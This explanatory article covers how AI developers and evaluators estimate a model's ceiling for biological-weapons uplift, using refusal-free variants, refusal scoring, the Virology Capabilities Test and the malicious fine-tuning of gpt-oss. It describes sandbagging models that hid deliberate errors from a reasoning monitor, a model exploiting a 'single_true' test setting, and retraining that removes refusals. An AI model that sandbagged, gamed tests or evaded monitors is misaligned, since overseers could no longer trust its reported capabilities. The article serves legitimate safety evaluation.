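# Estimating the Highest Biological Risk Capability an AI Model Can Be Made to Show

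## What a capability ceiling is and why thresholds depend on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain a lot of knowledge about biology. They can help a student work out why an experiment failed, and some of the same help would be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models have therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company requires stronger safeguards. Evaluators test whether a model has reached a threshold before the company releases it.

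Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a test question gets no credit for it. If it declines every question, it scores zero, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did when it refused hazardous biology questions. That score doesn't show what the model knows, because a model that knows no biology would get the same score as one that could coach a working virologist.

The zero isn't reassuring, because some people with bad intentions won't give up at the first refusal. They may look for a phrasing that gets an answer, retrain the model, or wait for someone else to retrain it and post the result. So the evaluator has to estimate the model's capability ceiling, which is the best performance a person could get out of it with a stated amount of effort. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability on a test.

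### Refusals, retraining and access to the model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Much of what that text contains, including virology, ends up encoded in the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output. In later safety training, the developer gives the model examples of requests paired with preferred responses, or scores the model's own responses and reinforces the better ones, until the model reliably declines the requests it should decline. This training changes the model's responses much more than its knowledge, which is why a reworded request will sometimes get an answer when the plain one did not.

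Many companies also run classifiers, which are separate programs that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. The same parameters can therefore be released as quite different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available by application to organisations doing biomedical research. A biology test run on Fable would mostly measure the safeguards.

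For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested several variants of OpenAI's flagship model that shared the same parameters but had different safeguards. On one benchmark of hazardous requests, the variants with full production safeguards refused every request. An early variant with the external classifiers switched off refused about 2%. A refusal-free model, which developers keep for testing and call "helpful-only" or "railfree", refused none. Judging capability directly from these results would give contradictory estimates for the same parameters, ranging from helpless to highly capable.

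Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, and businesses use it for ordinary purposes, such as getting a model to write in a house style. Because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, it can also weaken or undo safety training, and it can teach the model more about a subject. A model may therefore score higher after fine-tuning because it has stopped refusing, because it has learned something, or both.

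Whether an outsider can fine-tune a model freely depends on who holds its parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and users send in text and get text back. This lets the developer watch for misuse, tighten the filters, or cut off a user. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The distinction is not always clear-cut, since some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, and thieves could steal a closed model's parameters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists both releasing weights and opening fine-tuning to customers as changes that can call for reassessing a model.

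Even with refusals out of the way, evaluators can't test a model by having it help make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that stand in for the hazardous one. Some are written questions about laboratory problems. Others are closer to practical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which the model had to plan and check changes to three harmless organisms, entirely in simulation. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and safeguards.) Proxies introduce a source of error unrelated to refusals. A model could do well on the harmless version and fail on the real one, where the organism behaves differently and the problem hasn't been simplified beforehand. It could also fail the proxy for a reason unrelated to its biological ability, such as an awkward simulator,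 and do better on the real task.

### The definition, and why tests only give a lower bound

The ceiling has an exact definition. Take one model and one test. Let *m* stand for a method of getting performance out of the model, which could be anything from asking the question plainly to weeks of retraining. Let *S*(*m*) be the score the model reaches under that method, and *c*(*m*) what the method costs in money, skill, data and time. An effort budget *B* is the amount of these that the evaluator assumes an attacker has. Then the capability ceiling is

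*C*(*B*) = the largest *S*(*m*) over all methods *m* with *c*(*m*) ≤ *B*.

A larger budget can raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because every method the smaller budget covered is still available. A ceiling therefore isn't much use unless its budget is stated. Someone with unlimited money could "elicit" a perfect score from a weak model by training what amounts to a new and better model on top of it, and that score would provide no information about the risk of the original release.

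Now suppose an evaluator tries five methods, all within the budget, and keeps the best score. Those five are among the methods that the definition covers, so the best of them is at most *C*(*B*). It may be a good deal less, because the sixth method, the one nobody thought of, is covered too. However hard the evaluator works, the result is a lower bound on the ceiling. (Strictly, this holds apart from luck. A model can guess well on the day, or score highly because the answers had leaked into its training.)

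If the best observed score is at or above a threshold *T*, the model can reach *T* on that test, because someone working within the budget got it there. If the best score is below *T*, there are at least two possible explanations, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is right. The model may lack the ability, or the elicitation may have been weak. Weak elicitation can include unnoticed refusals, badly set-up tools, too little time per question, and sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is researching, and proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper estimate of how the model would score if it were trying.

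OpenAI's policy says the company wants its tests to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". It therefore uses the strongest available settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best current scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If the company plans to release the weights, it adds fine-tuning. It still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. A model's ceiling can therefore rise after release, even if its parameters stay the same, as more methods become affordable. The developer of an open-weight model can do nothing about this once the weights are released.

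### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides that its model must not discuss cricket and trains it to decline cricket questions. The developer's policy calls for extra safeguards on any model that could score 65% on a 100-question quiz about the laws of the game. The developer assumes that a determined cricket enthusiast would have $10,000 and a month to spend. All the numbers here are invented.

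| Version tested | Questions answered | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 12 | 6 | 6% |
| Refusals removed | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| After extra training on cricket material | 100 | 71 | 71% |

An evaluator who stopped at the first row would report a model 59 points short of the threshold. One who stopped at the second would report a model 7 points short, a gap only slightly larger than the five points or so that chance alone can move a score either way on a quiz of this length. The third row is 6 points over. If that training run cost less than $10,000 and took less than a month, the model's ceiling is at or above 71%, and the developer must add the extra safeguards even though the product its customers use does badly on the quiz. The ability is one cheap step away, meaning the model doesn't show it as shipped but would after a small, inexpensive change.

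Even the 71% is only a lower bound on the model's ceiling. A second engineer with the same budget and a better idea might reach 78%. If the developer had set its threshold at 75%, all three results in the table would fall below it, even though the model's ceiling might be above it.

A score that excludes refusals isn't a reliable lower bound on what a model can do. In the first row, the shipped model answered 12 questions and got 6 right, so excluding refusals would raise its score from 6% to 50%. SecureBio does something similar in its GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, where "refusal-corrected" scores exclude the questions a model refused. In the cricket case, the correction brings the score much closer to 58%, but the 12 answered questions may be easier or harder than the rest. A different 12 could have given a score of 80%, which is higher than anyone had got from the model on the full quiz.

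The correction hardly matters for a variant that rarely refuses. SecureBio's four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between about 59% and 62%, after correction, on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology. The human expert baseline is 21.6%. The variants had very different safeguards, so we would expect such similar scores if the safeguards hide the ability without removing it.

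### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Unlike the cricket threshold, which was a number, real biology thresholds describe people and weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, found that published policies typically contain "slight variations on the same core capability or outcome-based threshold". This core is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

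OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, which cover biological and chemical weapons together. A model is High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". This assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, connected to the right equipment, it could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security around its parameters. If a model is Critical, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

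Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 applies to systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic revised this definition in 2026. The policy's notes describe the users as a well-resourced team, with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the relevant expertise, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

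Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale in the company's reference scenarios. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they already had.

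The fixed baseline years in these definitions matter because a company that compared each model with last year's could find only a small improvement every time and never reach a threshold. The definitions also imply different effort budgets, though none gives a figure. A lone novice probably can't run a serious fine-tuning project (though they may be able to download the results of someone else's), but a team with millions of dollars and several PhDs certainly can. An estimate of the ceiling that is adequate for CB-1 may therefore be too low for CB-2, even for the same model and test.

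Developers still have to translate these descriptions into test scores. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance on its automated tests, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs those results with its other evidence and may ask for slower, more expensive studies before it decides. Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

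### Where current models stand

OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that scores on the tests for High were slightly lower than those of earlier models, and that there was a little net progress on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models belong at Critical but is "not so confident that they don't", and sandbagging is one of his worries.

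In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2. That presumably leaves it at CB-1, the same level as its slightly weaker predecessor.

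| Model | Released | Lower biology threshold | Upper biology threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High: met | Critical: not declared met |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1: met | CB-2: not met, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | CB-1: presumably met | CB-2: not met |

The two columns of ratings rest on different kinds of argument. A developer can declare that a model has reached High or CB-1 from a lower bound alone, because better elicitation could only raise the capability that tests have already shown. To declare that a model has not reached Critical or CB-2, the developer needs some reason to think that the model's ceiling is below that threshold, and test scores alone don't provide one. The leading models have already passed the lower thresholds, so decisions about them now depend on the second, harder kind of argument.

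The evidence on Mythos 5.2 shows the difficulty. In one exercise, teams that included specialists in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) worked with the model and wrote reports on their results. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment." Taken at face value, these results put the model far from replacing a world-leading specialist. But the teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might have come more from the product and its tools than from the model's own ability. Better tools might have raised the scores somewhat, or hardly at all. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had pushed the model past the threshold, but he complained that Anthropic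 had not made clear what higher score would have shown that it had.

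## Testing the model with its refusals removed

To show that its model is below a capability threshold, a developer has to argue that no affordable method would bring the model up to it. Outsiders have fewer methods with a closed model because they can't freely retrain its parameters. They can reword their requests, connect the model to tools, let it work for longer, and try to get past the refusals and classifiers. An attacker who gets past every safeguard has a model that answers everything, and evaluators can start with such a model by removing its refusals. If they run it at its highest settings with good tools and ask it hard questions, the result should be close to the worst that an outsider could reach.

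This kind of test in effect assumes that defeating the safeguards takes no effort. A real attacker has to spend some of their limited time and resources on defeating them, so an evaluator who matches the attacker's skill, tools and patience will tend to overstate what the attacker can achieve. The evaluator also doesn't have to predict which workaround somebody will find next year. The result still applies if the developer loosens the safeguards for some customers. SecureBio raises this possibility for classifiers, which a developer may switch off for trusted users.

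OpenAI relies on this approach for its upper threshold, Critical, because it trains its models to refuse many of the requests that would reveal Critical-level abilities. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship before GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI included Critical-level test results for a version with its refusals removed. No version reached the indicative threshold on any of the four current tests, and the company concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical.

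The refusal-free version didn't always do better. In one test, the model had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The standard version scored 0.40 and the refusal-free version 0.35, against an indicative threshold of 0.60. On two other prediction tests, the refusal-free version was slightly ahead. These gaps may only be noise, but removing refusals changes the model and could make it slightly less capable. It makes sense to run both versions and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

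### Several versions of one model

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's parameters under six safeguard configurations. The table's last column gives the share of requests that each configuration refused on the benchmark of hazardous requests mentioned earlier.

| Version | Model's own refusals | External classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Present | Off | 2% |
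| Classifiers off, updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three versions) | Present | On | 100% |

Testers use the refusal-free version to measure capability and the production versions to see what customers would encounter. The versions with the classifiers off show what would happen if the classifiers failed and the model's own training were the only safeguard. Testing these versions revealed the problem SecureBio considered most consequential. Without classifiers, earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this benchmark, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a refusal rate of 100% and missed this. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the result.

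SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. The 18 days between first access and the final report were enough to run many automated tests but gave people little time to explore what a new model can do. An attacker could keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

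### Reasoning effort

Current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can control how much they do this with a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says the company used the lowest settings for safety tests, such as whether the model gives out disallowed content, because most people use the model that way. It used the maximum for capability tests, since an attacker with a hard problem can wait longer for an answer.

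OpenAI says that testing at maximum effort gives "an upper bound of capabilities", but in the same document it describes its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". These can both be right. If extra reasoning doesn't hurt, the maximum setting should give the best result of the available settings, but that result is a lower bound on the model's capability ceiling.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and plots scores as a curve across levels of effort. To see why this helps, suppose two models take the cricket quiz from the previous section.

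| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 60% |

If a report gave only the maximum scores, the two models would look equal. But Model A gets nearly its full score even at the low setting, and its curve has flattened, so more reasoning probably won't add much. Model B is still improving at the highest setting. If the threshold were 65%, we should worry more about B, because a user might make it work for longer in some other way, such as by running it repeatedly and having it check its own answers. A would be the greater concern at a threshold of 55%, because anyone could get it past that score with little reasoning.

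For its virology test, OpenAI also estimated how much money and time each level of effort would take. In the notation of the previous section, this gives *S*(*m*) against *c*(*m*) for one family of methods, so a reader can start to see what a given amount of effort would achieve. The GPT-5.6 family has a flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. All three passed the virology test's indicative threshold, and OpenAI treated them all as High, the first time it had given that rating to the smaller models in a family.

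Tools are another part of full effort, though their importance depends on the task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 68% on a test of specialist biology knowledge, both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. A model answering a written question has little use for such software. We shouldn't expect the same result on a task with many steps, where the model has to run programs and correct its own mistakes.

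### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology score developers cite most comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The full version has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, with an emphasis on troubleshooting failed experiments. Some depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and seldom write down. SecureBio chose methods that could have harmful uses but left out openly hazardous material, so the VCT is itself a proxy task.

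PhD-level virologists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, the model must select every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024, so random guessing produces a very low score.

The test is hard for people too. According to OpenAI, the 36 expert virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as the indicative threshold. SecureBio's latest report gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. The human and model scores aren't perfectly comparable, because experts often answered only some of the questions.

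GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its classifiers off, nearly three times the expert baseline and roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The result is strong evidence that the model could help someone troubleshoot virology experiments on paper, and it fits OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High. It is much less useful for judging whether the model is Critical. GPT-5.5 had already scored 52% in April, more than any expert who had taken the test. When every new model scores far above the experts, another three points are little evidence about whether the model could help a specialist develop something new.

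SecureBio ran three other tests of knowledge, and the results were mixed:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The model's score fell.
- World-Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. The model's score fell here too.

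The model still scored far above the median expert on all of these tests. On World-Class Biology, the test of the rarest knowledge, GPT-6 Astra had already scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol (61.6% against 67.6%), so the score of OpenAI's flagship has now fallen twice in a row. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". The results don't show why the scores fell. OpenAI may have trained the newer models with other priorities, or SecureBio's way of asking questions may suit them less well, which would mean their real ability is higher than their scores.

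SecureBio also gave the refusal-free version the longer task of rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The rebuilt tools reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance.

SecureBio designed VCT-v2, a revised version of the VCT, to resist shortcuts, which are ways of finding the right answer without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. In a test with listed statements, for example, the true ones might be longer or more carefully worded than the false ones, and a model could pick up the pattern. A score that came from such patterns would not be a lower bound on ability in virology.

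In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. The correct number was always one. OpenAI found that some interim versions of its model had worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". The company has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

Shortcuts don't seem to explain the high virology scores. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on both versions of the VCT, and GPT-6 Astra got 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the revised version. If either model had relied heavily on the shortcuts that SecureBio removed, it should have done worse on the revised test. There may be other shortcuts that SecureBio hasn't noticed.

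### What to do with refused questions

SecureBio's 61% is a refusal-corrected score. OpenAI often uses a different figure, which it calls refusal-adjusted, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model faces *N* questions, refuses *R* of them and answers *K* correctly. Then

- the raw score is *K* / *N*
- the refusal-corrected score is *K* / (*N* − *R*)
- the refusal-adjusted score is (*K* + *R*) / *N*.

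The raw score counts every refusal as a wrong answer, while the adjusted score counts them all as right and so is the highest the model could have got on that run if it had answered everything. The corrected score is what the model would have got if it had done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. It always lies between the other two scores or equals one of them.

OpenAI published both raw and adjusted scores for GPT-6 Astra on its four tests for the High level. The choice between raw and adjusted scores can determine whether a model passes a threshold.

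| Test | Raw | Refusal-adjusted | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The third test is the only one where the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It has 60 questions, and the gap between the scores corresponds to 16 refusals. The raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers and the threshold is 48, so without refusals the model would have passed if it knew the answers to at least 10 of those 16 questions. It got about 86% of the other questions right, so it probably knew at least 10, unless the refused questions were much harder.

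A model can appear to improve on adjusted scores by refusing more. OpenAI warned about this with GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often than earlier models, and attributed the large jumps in some of the model's reported scores mostly to safety training. A model that refused every question would have a raw score of 0%, an adjusted score of 100%, and an undefined corrected score, since the calculation would divide zero by zero.

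Corrected scores can also mislead when a model answers few questions. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and refused almost nothing. Only GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4, which refused more than 90%, had higher corrected scores. Opus 4 answered too few questions to show that it has more knowledge of pathogens than GPT-5.5. SecureBio puts a warning sign beside such results in its charts, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, advises reading accuracy without refusals alongside the raw accuracy and the refusal rate.

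Deciding what counts as a refusal is also difficult. In some longer tasks, GPT-5.5 declined at first but then completed part of the work, or offered a "safer" alternative that answered the original question. An attacker could ignore the refusal and use the rest of the response, but SecureBio's corrected score drops those runs altogether, even where the model's work would have earned marks.

A corrected score also doesn't measure what ordinary customers can get from the model. SecureBio points out that its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show how well the model did on the questions it answered, not how much help is available under production safeguards.

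With a refusal-free model, *R* is close to zero and all three scores are nearly the same, which is a good practical reason to prefer such a model. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, has three published virology scores (55.8%, 57.8% and 63.1%), which differ partly in how the testers handled refusals.

### Two scientists and a refusal-free model

Written tests can only cover problems that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI piloted a more open test on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Turner quotes the account of it in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question the refusal-free model in a secure setting, to see whether it would produce sensitive information about existing or new biological threats. They kept their questions short and open-ended, as someone without specialist knowledge might when starting to look for ideas.

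OpenAI published only the experts' overall verdict because the details could be dangerous. The verdict was that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

The verdict is somewhat reassuring, and it carries more weight than one on an ordinary model would, since the experts can hardly have mistaken a refusal for a lack of ideas. But the pilot imitated a person with little knowledge asking simple questions, and one way a model can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop something new. An expert would ask better questions, follow up the promising answers and discard the bad ones, and the pilot provides little evidence about how far an expert could get with the model. It also involved only two people, and outsiders can't examine the conversations behind their judgement.

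### What the refusal-free model leaves out

A model with no refusals may still sandbag, or deliberately underperform, especially if it can tell that it is being tested. To study this risk, OpenAI instructed models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It also told the models to hide the sandbagging and had a second AI system check their written reasoning for signs of it. This monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's.

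The experiment shows that OpenAI might not notice if a model sandbagged, as the company acknowledges. It doesn't show that either model would sandbag unprompted, because both were following instructions. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. A low score from a refusal-free model is therefore weaker evidence of low capability than it would be if sandbagging were easy to detect.

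"Full effort" also overstates what evaluators can manage. In the open-ended part of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment, three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total with the test models. A well-resourced team could easily spend more than that in its first week, and would need to succeed only once.

The tools that people use with a model will also improve after the test, and the model itself may write some of the new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's success at rebuilding published biological AI tools suggests that a user could ask it for software that the evaluator didn't include in the test. A developer can respond by repeating the tests with better tools and tightening access if the results are worse. This is an important advantage of closed models, but only if the developer retests soon enough.

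Further training weakens the case more directly. Developers keep training their models, and the updated versions can need a new assessment. When OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026, it assessed them again, although it had rated the earlier versions only a month before. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological evaluations for the company's life-science model, including virology troubleshooting. Developers can manage these changes because they know about them. But if a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers decide what the model learns next, and testing the original without refusals doesn't measure what they could teach it.

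Someone who stole the parameters of a closed model could retrain it as freely as an open-weight one. They might even steal the version with its refusals already removed. The scores from testing that version would then roughly measure the capability the thief started with. To estimate how much more capable the thief could make the model, evaluators need malicious fine-tuning, in which they train the model further themselves, as an attacker would.

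## Fine-tuning the model as an attacker might

The case for malicious fine-tuning (MFT) is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can start retraining on the day of release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't undo that decision. If a developer learns a month after release that some retraining makes its model dangerous, it can warn people but can't withdraw the model, so it makes sense to find out beforehand.

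Most of the safeguards around a closed model no longer work once others have its weights. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can leave the classifiers off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as trivial. The model's own refusals remain, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says these are also much easier to remove when the weights are open. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow, so tests of the shipped version may become more misleading.

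Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to retrain a model, and even running the largest ones is expensive. Inkling, an open-weight model from July 2026, needs at least 2 TB of graphics-processor memory when uncompressed, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). But only one group has to do the retraining. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and post the result for people who know nothing about training to download.

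A score after MFT is still only a lower bound on the model's capability ceiling. But if a developer who has better tools, more computing power and closer knowledge of the model than an attacker still can't get it over the threshold, the attacker probably can't either. This gives the developer a positive reason to think the ceiling is below the threshold, which no test of the shipped model could provide. The argument fails if the attacker has something the developer lacked, such as better data or a technique invented after the test.

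This kind of fine-tuning requires the developer to build the model it is worried about, and a published account might help somebody else build one. Even so, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that a worst-case assessment requires such fine-tuning, but adds that it remains unclear how to make the estimates rigorous.

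### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a study of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) worked with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They objected to the usual practice of reporting only how often the released version of an open-weight model refused unsafe requests.

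OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High, the lower of the company's two capability thresholds, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The second question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A model below High could still be the most dangerous one available for download, and a model above High could add little risk if several others had already reached that level.

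Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect relevant biology data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. How large a budget to assume is partly a policy choice. They also assumed that the attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could wouldn't need OpenAI's model, so releasing it would make much less difference to them.

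These assumptions leave out some indirect routes. METR (2025), an independent AI evaluator that reviewed the study, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with little money could then start from a much stronger model. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

The training had two stages. In the first, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards the better attempts. Here, OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model's performance on general benchmarks held up.

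The second stage was meant to make the model better at biology. OpenAI trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser while it worked, because the company had already found that browsing raises scores on its biology tests. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers would have tools as good. It tested the result at the highest reasoning effort.

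OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned model with several others:

- o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The researchers used a refusal-free version, to stand for what an attacker might get from a closed model by working around its safeguards.
- DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were leading open-weight models at the time. OpenAI did not fine-tune these.
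- Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product reportedly built on DeepSeek R1. It gave a rough idea of how much browsing could add to an open model.

### The biology results

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. Most of the questions are harmless proxies, and gpt-oss refused many questions on only one test, the long-form questions about biological threats.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open models |
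|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | gpt-oss one point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54% | o3 higher | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | o3 higher | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | o3 higher | Clearly better than all three |

The one-point difference on tacit knowledge is too small to mean much. In OpenAI's model card, which reports on the release version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final one, o3 scores highest on this test too. The 80% expert baseline is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Every model in the model card scores above 63% and none scores above 80%, so whether these models are "better than experts" on this test depends on which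 baseline is used.

Fine-tuning made the most obvious difference on the long-form questions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Other open models did about as well once OpenAI got around their refusals. Bringing out this ability in gpt-oss therefore took one easy step, and people could already get it from other open models. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models have publicly available "uncensored" versions, so someone would very likely have made one of gpt-oss even if OpenAI's researchers had never tried.

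For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then asked what had gone wrong in a flawed run. Twelve other experts took the test to set the baseline. Even before fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models, which is the study's best evidence that its release added to the capabilities people could already download. However, no model reached the expert baseline, and o3 scored higher than gpt-oss.

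The model was furthest behind the experts on the protocol questions, which ask it to find an error in a published laboratory procedure from a description of the failed result. OpenAI noticed this gap early and gave the model extra training for this skill, but it still scored below the experts. This is evidence for a lower capability ceiling, because a weakness that remains after targeted training is less likely to be a failure of elicitation. But GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model from 2026, also scored below the experts, so a model can have a great deal of biological ability and still fall short on this test.

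SecureBio ran its own tests on the fine-tuned model, including a text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, since gpt-oss can't process images. Averaged over four tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI reports that, on this wider set of work, SecureBio found gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The two comparisons with o3 may differ because a model can match another on short questions but fall behind on longer tasks, where early mistakes carry through to the end.

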